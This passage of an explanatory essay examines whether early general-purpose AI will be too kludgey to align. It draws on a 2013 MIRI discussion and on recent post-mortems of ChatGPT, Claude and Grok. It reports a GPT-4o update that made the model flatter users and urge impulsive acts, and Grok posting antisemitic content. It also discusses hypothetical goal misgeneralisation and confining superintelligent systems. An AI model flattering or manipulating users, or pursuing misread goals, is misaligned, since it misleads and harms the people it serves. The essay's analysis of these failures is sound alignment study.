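# Will the First General-Purpose AI Systems Be Too Kludgey to Align Robustly?

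## What would make an AI system too much of a kludge to align?

The kludge argument in AI safety holds that engineers will probably build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) by bolting together whatever works, and that a system built this way will probably not pursue its makers' intentions reliably. An AGI is a system able to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made the first of these claims on 27 October 2013 in a discussion of the institute's strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he expects the easiest and fastest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", where narrow algorithms each do a single kind of task. He compared this with autopilot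 software, whose developers want guarantees about the limits of its behaviour and so choose a very different architecture from the one that would solve the problem with the least design effort.

That remark means only that the quick route and the safe route lead to different architectures. The second half of the argument appears in a LessWrong comment thread that had begun by the end of November 2013, under the post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. One commenter suspected that a large organisation could use many people and a lot of computing power to build a "Kludge AI" and let it stumble into recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. He did not expect Google's attempt at the time to succeed, but thought that one with the computing power and researchers of 35 years later very well might. He considered the result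 "very unlikely to yield something capable of Friendliness". "Friendly" was then the word for what people now call aligned, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used it for a benevolent artificial intelligence. The commenter was almost certainly Muehlhauser, because the post recommends "Luke's comments", a reply thanks Luke for two of them, and the idea matches what Muehlhauser had said in October.

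Five people took part in the October conversation: Muehlhauser; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI; Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysics postdoc at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements.

Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and Karnofsky joined its technical staff in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, as Fortune (2025) reported. Steinhardt is an associate professor at Berkeley and runs Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for analysing and interpreting AI systems, according to SCAI's conference profile, *Jacob Steinhardt*. Muehlhauser leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to his staff page, *Luke Muehlhauser*.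 Yudkowsky has since co-written a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His institute, MIRI, has largely given up on the technical route it was defending in 2013. In its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research and made a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development its objective.

In 2013, the main disagreement was about how early safety has to enter a design. Yudkowsky thought a project would have to work with safety in mind from the start. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful cognitive engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in the process they can add it. Amodei doubted that an AI containing a perceptual system would necessarily be dangerous, even though nobody could follow exactly how such systems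 worked. He also suspected that many potentially world-ending AIs would first make some disabling mistake about how the world works. Yudkowsky replied that although a system has to work to be safe, it can work without being safe. According to MIRI's record, Karnofsky thought many of the hardest problems would be best solved later, when people had more advanced AI tools to help them.

### Kludges and clean designs

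A kludge (or kluge) is a working system assembled from ill-matched parts and patches, without a unifying design that explains why it works. An example is a payroll spreadsheet that ten people have extended over fifteen years, with a hidden column that corrects an old rounding error and a macro that fails if anyone renames a sheet. It calculates everyone's pay correctly every month, but nobody can say how it will handle a change in the tax rules without testing it.

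In a clean design, each part has a stated function, and people can predict the system's behaviour from a structure they understand. A command that sorts the rows of that same spreadsheet can be clean. One standard method, merge sort, splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two front items. A list of one item is already in order, and merging two ordered lists always gives an ordered list. So a correct implementation works on lists of any length, including lists nobody has tested.

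Most real systems fall somewhere between these. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a forum post of the same period about the programme of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued that even a provably friendly design would pick up compromises and errors when people implemented it, so its builders would need the same protections as the builders of a less principled design.

Yudkowsky's own proposal called for "lawful probabilistic reasoning combined with a transparent utility function", where a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes and so determines what the system tries to bring about. Rigour mattered most in the parts that set policy and the parts that change the system itself, and he allowed a good deal of freedom elsewhere. When Amodei asked about a statistical vision module of the kind Google might release, Yudkowsky was basically happy to attach it to a Friendly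 AI, provided that its learning algorithm was well understood and that it made no policy decisions. He was gloomy about starting from a finished conglomerate and trying to fit a safe architecture on top. He thought individual pieces might be worth salvaging, but that the conglomerate as a whole probably could not be made safe this way.

The argument was about a system's overall architecture, and above all the parts that determine its aims and how it changes itself. The argument was not that one opaque component makes a system too kludgey to align.

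### What robust alignment asks for

An AI system is aligned when what it tries to do matches what the people responsible for it intend. A diagnostic program that misreads an X-ray has made an error of competence. One that reads the X-ray correctly but reports whichever finding earns the clinic more money is misaligned, unless the clinic intended that, in which case the clinic is at fault. Alignment is robust if it survives three things that ordinary testing covers badly, all of which came up in the 2013 conversation.

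The first is a new situation, which the transcript calls a context change. If 1,000 identical, independent trials had gone well, Yudkowsky would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. (Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, gives 1 in 1,002.) But the figure holds only if the next trial takes place under the same conditions. Ten thousand successes in simulation don't establish the chance of failure on the first attempt in the real world, because the conditions have changed.

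A system must also stay aligned under strong optimisation. As it becomes more capable, it can reach its aims in new ways, and an aim that looked harmless may stop being so. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way of getting them to smile. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them. Its goal hasn't changed, but the programmers had misread what produced its earlier good behaviour. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because it would be strange for an AI with a detailed model of what makes people smile to have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers never knew what the goal was. He was mostly comfortable with the learning algorithms of 2013 at their existing level of power, but much less comfortable with the idea of running them on a computer the size of the moon.

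A system may also modify itself, either by rewriting its own code or weights or by designing a successor. Yudkowsky regarded every such change as a potentially critical failure, because an error in the part that directs the changes can alter what the system is for from then on. He worried less about ordinary learning within a fixed set of algorithms.

### How present systems are made

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of multiplication, addition and a simple non-linear step. Its adjustable numbers are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them or more. The weights are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program starts them at more or less random values, measures the network's error on some examples, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and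 moves every weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats the measurement and adjustment an enormous number of times.

In pretraining, the examples are passages of text and the task is to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, which are graded by a human rater, another model, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The training program then shifts the weights to make highly graded outputs more likely. An agent is a model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending a query, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it.

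### Four places for a mess

"Messy" can describe at least four parts of such a system, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The core recipe is the architecture and training procedure that people write down. For a typical language model, it is a transformer (a kind of neural network that lets each position in a text draw on other positions) trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. Such a recipe is fairly short, and each part has a stated purpose. Muehlhauser imagined a kluge whose recipe was itself messy, with many separate algorithms that engineers had wired together.

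The learned internals are the computations that training leaves in the weights. A short recipe can still produce messy internals, because it specifies how to search for a working network but not what the search will find. Transparency is how well people can tell from these internals what the system computes and why. Amodei was talking about the internals when he brought up perceptual systems, and so was Yudkowsky when he warned that opaque representations leave programmers with only an outside view. The 2013 conversation therefore already mixed two kinds of mess.

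The surrounding system is everything developers attach to the model: prompts, filters, tools, memory, routers that send different requests to different models, and, during training, the reward code and test environments. A bank could run its customer assistant on a well-documented model and still put it behind four filters from three suppliers, with two of the filters contradicting each other.

Finally, motives are whatever the system pursues across situations. Clean motives would be a single stable goal, or a few goals with a clear order among them. Messy motives would be a bundle of habits, drives and rules that different circumstances set off, much like most people's motives. An AI with clean motives can still be unsafe. The AI that turns everything into paperclips, a stock example Yudkowsky used in the conversation, has a single stable goal.

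A system can easily be clean in one of these places and messy in another. A chess program that learns by playing against itself has a recipe that fits in a few pages, its objective is to win, and its surroundings are just a board and a clock, yet nobody can read its strategy off the weights. Tax software is nearly the reverse. It may have no learned internals, and an accountant can look up any single rule, but there are thousands of rules that modify one another's exceptions, so reading them one at a time gives little idea of how they will combine.

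### The argument in two premises

With these terms the argument of 2013 comes out as follows.

1. The first general-purpose AI systems will be kludges.
2. People cannot robustly align a kludge, or are very unlikely to manage it.
3. So the first general-purpose AI systems will probably not be robustly aligned.

Muehlhauser defended the first premise mainly by arguing that evolution had produced general intelligence without any insight. The second premise was supported by a worry, raised in the conversation, that people cannot predict what a system will do in new conditions if they do not understand how it forms its policies.

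Either premise can be true without the other. The first systems might be kludges that turn out to be quite alignable, or kludges might be hopeless to align but somebody might get to AGI first with a cleaner design. The argument also needs both premises to be about messiness in the same part of the system. If the first systems are messy only in their filters and routers, but messiness blocks alignment only when it is in the motives, then both premises are true in some sense and the conclusion does not follow. This is the argument's easiest mistake to miss, because the word "kludge" covers all four places.

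Muehlhauser hedged both premises, using "probably" in one and "very unlikely" in the other. If someone gives the first premise an 80% chance, and gives robust alignment a 20% chance if that premise is true, then the chance that the first systems are kludges and not robustly aligned is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The total chance that they aren't robustly aligned is at least that high, because a clean design can also be misaligned.

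The strong version of the second premise is that a kludge cannot be robustly aligned, no matter how much money or effort goes into it. The weak version is that aligning a kludge is possible, but harder and more expensive than aligning a clean design. Muehlhauser's comment and Yudkowsky's pessimism about retrofitting are close to the strong version, though both men hedged. Steinhardt's sliding scale amounts to the weak version, because he holds that adding safety late requires extra technical work.

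If the strong version is right, the choice is between building something else and building nothing. If the weak version is right, developers could align the system with extra work, but they might not do that work before they deploy. The outcome could then be nearly as bad as if the strong version were right. Muehlhauser's comment describes large near-term incentives for governments and companies to race towards kludge AI. In a race, developers might all skip work that they could have done with ten more years.

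### What would count against each premise

In the LessWrong thread, Muehlhauser himself described how the first premise could fail. Philosophical insight might let a small group outpace the kludge builders, an idea he took from the physicist David Deutsch. The clearest refutation would therefore be a first AGI whose makers had a theory of why it worked before they switched it on. Weaker evidence could also count against messiness in the surrounding system or in the network's internals, though a short recipe for building the system would not settle either question. It would be evidence against a messy surrounding system if engineers could remove most of the patches around a leading system with little loss of ability. Evidence against messy internals would be a description of the network's computations as a modest number of general mechanisms, which researchers could use to predict its behaviour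 on inputs they had not yet tried.

A sympathetic reader in the thread questioned the second premise, suggesting that making a kludge AI safe looked impossible but might still be "the less-impossible option". Muehlhauser agreed that this could be so. Goal stability and value-loading (getting the right values into a system) might prove surprisingly feasible in a kludge, so that people could "bolt on" Friendliness. He added that people might also keep superintelligent systems confined indefinitely and use them to deal with the unconfined ones. That outcome would undermine the practical conclusion but not the premise, since a confined system can be safe without being aligned.

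In principle, one robustly aligned kludge would refute the strong version, but it would be hard to recognise. A long record of good conduct under familiar conditions is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky declined to accept; he did not believe that statistical testing could provide even a 90% guarantee for a superintelligence. Good conduct would be more persuasive if it held up when testers moved the system well outside its training conditions, pushed much harder on its objectives and let it help build a successor, and if some account of its internals explained why.

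Testing the weak version requires comparing systems of similar ability. If the messier ones neither take more work to align nor fail more often when conditions change, the weak version is wrong. Anyone who runs that comparison must first specify which of the four places they are measuring. The comparison is also difficult because nobody has yet built a general-purpose system with clean learned internals.

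## Are the first general-purpose systems being built as kludges?

In 2013 there was no general-purpose AI system against which to check the first premise, so people who expected a kludge had to argue from evolution, the history of software and the habits of AI researchers. People still dispute whether any system of 2026 counts as AGI, but a single frontier model can write software, translate and prove theorems, and the companies that build such models have published some frank accounts of how the models work and fail.

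### Why people expected a kludge

Muehlhauser cited evolution as a precedent. By his account, it made general intelligence from kludged-together specialised modules, some highly general learning algorithms and a lot of computing power. This shows that general intelligence can be built without a theory of intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about what the resulting system will look like. In the October conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky raised the hypothesis that most of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) does more or less the same thing throughout, which he found very plausible. If so, evolution relied heavily on one general mechanism copied many times.

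In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, from January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala expected a team that was ready to use all sorts of imperfect heuristics to have a decisive lead over a team working from pure theory. Their example was OpenCog, an AGI project that combined many cognitive mechanisms and gave the system human-like drives. People at the Singularity Institute had told them that a theory of friendliness would instead speed up the building, because it would settle architectural questions that every AGI builder faces. As Fox and Sotala paraphrased the institute's view, everyone else would succeed only when hardware allowed crude, near-brute-force methods to work. Yudkowsky complained in the comments about "strawmanning", so the paraphrase may be unfair, but the prediction in it has held up fairly well. Fox and Sotala were right that nobody would wait for the theory but wrong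 about OpenCog, which never became one of the leading systems.

Yudkowsky's own reason was that AI researchers had always put effort first into finding algorithms that work and only afterwards into interpreting them. In his view, they make the internals transparent if that is easy, and otherwise give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt disagreed about the order. He said researchers usually begin with some theoretical justification, add more if the idea works, and have to understand part of what they have built to debug it. He called the process "very interleaved". Yudkowsky answered that justifying a method is different from making its internals transparent, and that the main pressure is still towards performance. Steinhardt agreed that this was the problem.

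In the same exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Both men thought the field had become happier with methods that had theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Networks with billions of weights that nobody could read then took over, which fits Yudkowsky's account of researchers' priorities much better than it fits the trend they thought they saw.

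Programmers had their own version of this argument, which Gabriel described in *The Rise of Worse is Better* as a contrast between two schools of software design. Designers in the MIT style want what he called "the right thing", which ranks a simple interface above a simple implementation and allows no incorrectness. Designers in the New Jersey style, who made the Unix operating system and the C language, put a simple implementation first and accept gaps elsewhere.

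Gabriel illustrated the difference with an interrupt that arrives while the operating system is halfway through a long job for a program. The right thing is to back out, restore the program to its earlier state and restart the job after the interrupt. Unix instead let the routine finish and sometimes returned an error code, so everyone who wrote Unix programs had to add a check and a retry. This kept the operating system simple by moving the complication into other people's code. He thought software of this kind would usually win. It runs on cheap machines and spreads while it still does only 50% to 80% of what people want, and by the time anyone improves it to 90%, its users have learned to expect less. Programmers also learn to give up some safety in exchange for performance.

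This gives the kludge forecast only limited support. The software that spreads in Gabriel's story is simple inside, and he grouped classic AI programs with the big complex systems that take too long to finish. He also warned against concluding that C was the right vehicle for AI, because the half-finished version has to be basically right and in that case it wasn't. The order of events is the part that carries over. A developer releases something that does most of what people want, then patches it while they use it.

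Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He said that academic fields often reduce to simple essences, whereas organisms and industries improve through many small changes. The speed of the best locomotive, for example, rose fairly smoothly over the decades, and the biggest jumps accounted for little of the gain. On this view, we should not expect a single discovery to deliver general intelligence, and Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away.

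Hanson also said that a big, sudden innovation that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. Large language models look much like this, since one training method improved translation, programming and question answering all at once. He could still be right in a different way if training fills the network with specialised tools, and only evidence from inside the weights can settle whether it does.

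### Why a few general methods might be enough

The case for expecting something simpler comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019), a reinforcement learning researcher, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power won in the end by a large margin. He wrote that researchers tend to treat the available computing power as fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. By then, the built-in knowledge has complicated the program in ways that make the extra computing power harder to use.

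His evidence came from four fields. In 1997 a chess program based on massive, deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning through self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced their hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with neural networks that build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

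Sutton chose these cases after the results were in, and even the winning systems did not rely purely on general methods. The chess program used special hardware and software, as he acknowledges, and convolution builds in human knowledge about images. The cases support the claim that the share of hand-built knowledge falls over time.

People who cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as a prediction of clean AI tend to leave out its remark that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term". A company with a product to release this quarter is working in the short term. So even if Sutton is entirely right, the systems people can use at any given moment will contain many hand-made additions, some of which the next generation will make unnecessary.

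Sutton's other remark is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe them and to build in only the methods that can find and capture the complexity. He was therefore predicting that a short recipe would produce complicated results. He and Muehlhauser disagree about the core recipe, but Sutton's essay gives no reason to expect the learned internals to be tidy.

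### The recipe in two formulas

Pretraining minimises one quantity, which measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. The text consists of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and xₜ is the token at position t. p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. Σₜ means the sum over every position, and dividing by T turns the sum into an average. Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so the minus sign makes the result positive. A position where the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.69 to the sum, and one where it gives a probability of only 0.01 contributes about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce L.

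Reinforcement learning then maximises a second quantity, which in a common version is:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x; θ) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The prompt is x, and the model's whole response is y. The reward r(x, y) is the grade for that response. π(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model with its current weights writes y in answer to x. It comes from the same network as before, by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. π₀ is the same probability for the model as it was before this stage. The logarithm of their ratio is positive when the model has become more likely to write y than it was, so this term penalizes the model for drifting away from its starting point. Its average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number β sets the size of the penalty, and some developers set it to zero. E means the average over many prompts and over the responses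 the model samples for them.

The training program has the model write several responses and compares their rewards, because a grade doesn't directly show which weights to change.

This, together with a description of the transformer, is most of the core recipe. A small working version takes a few hundred lines of code. On this point, Sutton's forecast was much more accurate than the prediction of a "massive kluge" of narrow algorithms. Nobody built these systems by connecting separate modules for grammar, chess and arithmetic. But Muehlhauser's account of evolution had also listed general learning algorithms and lots of computing power, which turned out to matter most.

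But a recipe can be short without anyone understanding why it works. Neither formula explains why a network that gets better at predicting text should also become able to find a fault in a computer program. Developers learned that it does by building larger networks and testing them. A theory that explained this in advance would most clearly refute the first premise, but no developer of a frontier model has had one.

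The formulas also leave two large matters open, namely where the text comes from and what goes into the reward.

### What developers add

Developers choose the training text by combining web pages, books, computer code and other material, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to keep, often by trying different proportions on smaller models. The choice directly affects training because L is an average over the mixture. If a developer doubles the share of code, errors on code count for twice as much.

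OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training stages that follow pretraining. The company fine-tunes the pretrained base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people and by existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. When it updates a model already in use, it often makes many small adjustments to this process, tests them independently, and then combines them into one model.

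The reward signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for how models should behave, and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published the formula, but the simplest one that fits its description is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Each numbered r is a separate grader, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. This introduces a kludge into the core recipe. J is as short as before, but r now combines graders with different purposes. OpenAI says that each signal "has its quirks", and nobody has a theory that gives the right weights.

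Developers add more parts around the finished network. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. Classifiers are usually smaller models that check messages or answers and block some of them. Routers may choose between groups of servers as well as between models. In an agent, the program that runs the model in a loop (the harness) also keeps the session history and removes old material to save space or time.

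Engineers fit these parts to one another by hand. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem on its coding agent, explains that each model behaves slightly differently and that engineers spend time before each release tuning the harness and the product to it. On 4 March, they lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program appeared to have frozen. Their tests had found only a slight loss of intelligence, but users noticed that the agent seemed less intelligent, even though the model's weights were the same. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

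### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers described this kind of trouble well before language models became products. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates later. A programmer saves a day by skipping the tidy solution, and everyone who touches the code afterwards loses a little time, much as a borrower pays interest. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems take on all the ordinary kinds of technical debt and some of their own.

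Sculley and colleagues' best-known principle is "changing anything changes everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one changes how the model uses the others. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether people will repay loans from their income and postcode. If the income data becomes less reliable and the bank retrains the model, it will rely more on postcode, although nobody touched the postcode data. The principle also covers training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data. They also described teams that correct one model by putting another on top of it, then find that improving the lower model makes the whole system worse. Another problem is that a system can influence the data that will later train it. They estimated that machine learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system, with the rest being code that connects its components.

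Those systems dated from the era of ad-click prediction and used hand-chosen inputs and often many separate models. Large language models removed much of that apparatus because they take in plain text, but they made the mixing worse, since one set of weights now handles poetry, tax questions and malware analysis. Two of OpenAI's own investigations show the principle in current models.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the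 influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Tests of individual changes can miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the total reward for a candid answer exceeds the reward for a flattering one by 0.30, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.18, so each change would pass its own test. With any two, it leads by 0.06. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to push the model towards it.

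OpenAI also tested the combined model, but this did little to reveal the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive evaluations and user feedback, and later said this was the wrong decision. It changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release to reduce the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

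The more recent investigation, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), examines why ChatGPT began using the word "goblin" more often. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept rising with later models. OpenAI traced the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality. The reward signal for a personality called Nerdy had tended to give higher grades to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

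The training program gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured a playful style, some playful answers mentioned goblins, and reusing such answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce them. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool's developer prompt to suppress the goblin mentions.

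A reward for one optional feature affected a model that had never offered the feature, because model outputs were reused as training data. The goblins were harmless, but a harmful habit that was harder to spot could have spread the same way. Searching for one odd word is about as simple as an audit can be, yet the company first noticed the problem in November 2025 and did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4 came out some months later.

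### Faults between the parts

Other failures have come from the infrastructure that delivers a model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers user complaints in August and September 2025 that the company's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and says it aims for the same quality on each. Its engineers found three separate bugs whose effects overlapped, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

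One was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that engineers had configured for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). On 29 August a routine change to load balancing accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so people who had one request misrouted often had later ones misrouted too. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

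Another bug involved a workaround that had an effect nobody knew about. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks at random among the likely ones. In December 2024 the engineers noticed that on Google's TPU chips the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler was converting some of the steps to 32-bit numbers, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable.

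In late August 2025 the engineers fixed that mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain configurations. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the search and on whether debugging tools were on. The system was a kludge in that it had worked partly because of a patch whose full effect the engineers did not know.

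The April 2026 post-mortem on Claude Code describes a similar case, this time in the harness. The program normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session history for the model to refer to. On 26 March, engineers made a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it on every later turn. The model continued to edit files with less and less record of its reasons, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Anthropic says the bug was at the intersection of the harness's context handling, the programming interface and the model's extended reasoning. It got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause.

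On 16 April, engineers also added an instruction to the system prompt to make a wordy new model briefer. It told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final responses to 100 or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and found that the instruction lowered performance by 3% on one test for two models. They then removed it.

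Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed much more publicly. Late on 7 July 2025, an update to a code path upstream of the bot changed its behaviour, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the update let an outdated instruction into the system prompt, and that instruction led the bot to copy the tone and context of posts on X even when they were extremist. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode lasted 16 hours, according to *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025). The outdated instruction had interacted with a live feed of strangers' posts and with a model that follows instructions.

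Another problem appeared within days. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself MechaHitler. The programmer Willison (2025) reposted xAI's explanation and the company's admission that the model, when asked for its opinion, would look up what xAI or Musk had said. The surname problem is the feedback loop that Sculley and colleagues had warned about, except that it needed no retraining, because the system's earlier output came back through its search tool. xAI responded by adjusting the prompts.

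xAI blamed the July failure on the prompt and not on the underlying model. That may well be correct, but it is also the answer that would suit the company best, and the line between the two is not very clean. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation produces extremist posts only if the model's training has left it willing to write them.

### How much of this is a kludge?

A software engineer could fairly object that all large software systems are like this. Bank and airline systems also contain old workarounds, and a bad update can cause an outage in either. If a few embarrassing post-mortems are enough to show that a system is a kludge, then the first premise is true of nearly every large system, and we learn little about AI from it.

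The objection works quite well against the bugs in Anthropic's servers. A search for the most probable token has a right answer, and the same code gave that answer when engineers ran it on ordinary processors. Once they had found the fault, it was clear that it was a fault and what the correct behaviour would be. The reward cases are different because no specification states how much a thumbs-up should count against a grade for honesty. Nobody could have worked out from the list of reward signals that the model would flatter people or talk about goblins, so the engineers had to train the model to find out.

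These accounts can't show how common such failures are, because companies decide what goes in them and tend to publish them after users have noticed something. If a fault made a model slightly worse and nobody complained, there would be no post-mortem.

Some evidence also suggests that a leading model can do without many of its patches. Anthropic replaced the faulty approximate search with an exact one, with only a minor loss of efficiency. Customers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected by the problems with Claude Code in 2026. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that strips a frontier product down to its weights and a bare loop and measures what it can still do. But customers who build their own products on these models run a rough version of that experiment every day, and they would be unlikely to pay for the models if most of the ability lay in the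 developer's prompts and filters.

Muehlhauser pictured a patchwork that would make a system intelligent. The intelligence of present systems seems to come mainly from a short recipe and an enormous amount of computing, while the patchwork is in the reward signals, prompts and filters that shape their behaviour. This is worse for alignment than what Muehlhauser pictured. Yudkowsky wanted the greatest rigour in the parts of a system that set its policy. In a language model, one of those parts is the weighted sum of rewards, which developers tune by trial and error.

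## Are the computations inside a trained network a mess?

Developers choose the rewards, but nobody designs the computations that training leaves in the weights. The crux of the 2013 conversation was whether people can read those computations. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, "it will be because it's easier to do transparency than I think". Amodei replied that this seemed to be the "linchpin point" of the debate.

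Yudkowsky described a lucky case in which the AI's concepts turn out to be naturally transparent and it has only a few high-level goals, which people can also read easily. In the unlucky case, the AI pursues millions of goals a day. Someone who picks one finds gibberish, and the English translation takes five pages because it has to explain every concept. He thought extra effort would not be enough unless AI turned out to be naturally easy to read. Steinhardt asked why the concepts had to be transparent, since people cope without seeing one another's. Yudkowsky answered that people share a visual cortex, an auditory cortex and a language. He also worried that people would have to rely on some goal-directed process in the AI for explanations.

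### How researchers read a network

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can record all of these numbers, called activations, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. Many neurons (units that each produce one of the numbers) respond to several seemingly unrelated things rather than standing for just one.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts, A, B and C, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, with strength 1, reading along A's direction gives 1. Reading along B's or C's gives cos 120°, or −0.5, which a common non-linear step turns into 0. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the readings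 are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for each of them and −1 for C, so the network still picks out the right pair, but at half the strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are active at once. This is usually true of text. A soup recipe, for example, involves few of the concepts a model has learned.

To undo superposition, researchers train a substitute for part of the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute used 30 million features, artificial neurons that are rarely active and often correspond to a single recognisable concept. The researchers looked at the passages that activated a feature and gave it a label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". They then traced which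 features strengthened or weakened which others to produce a particular answer, and drew the result as an attribution graph. A group of connected features that does one job is called a circuit.

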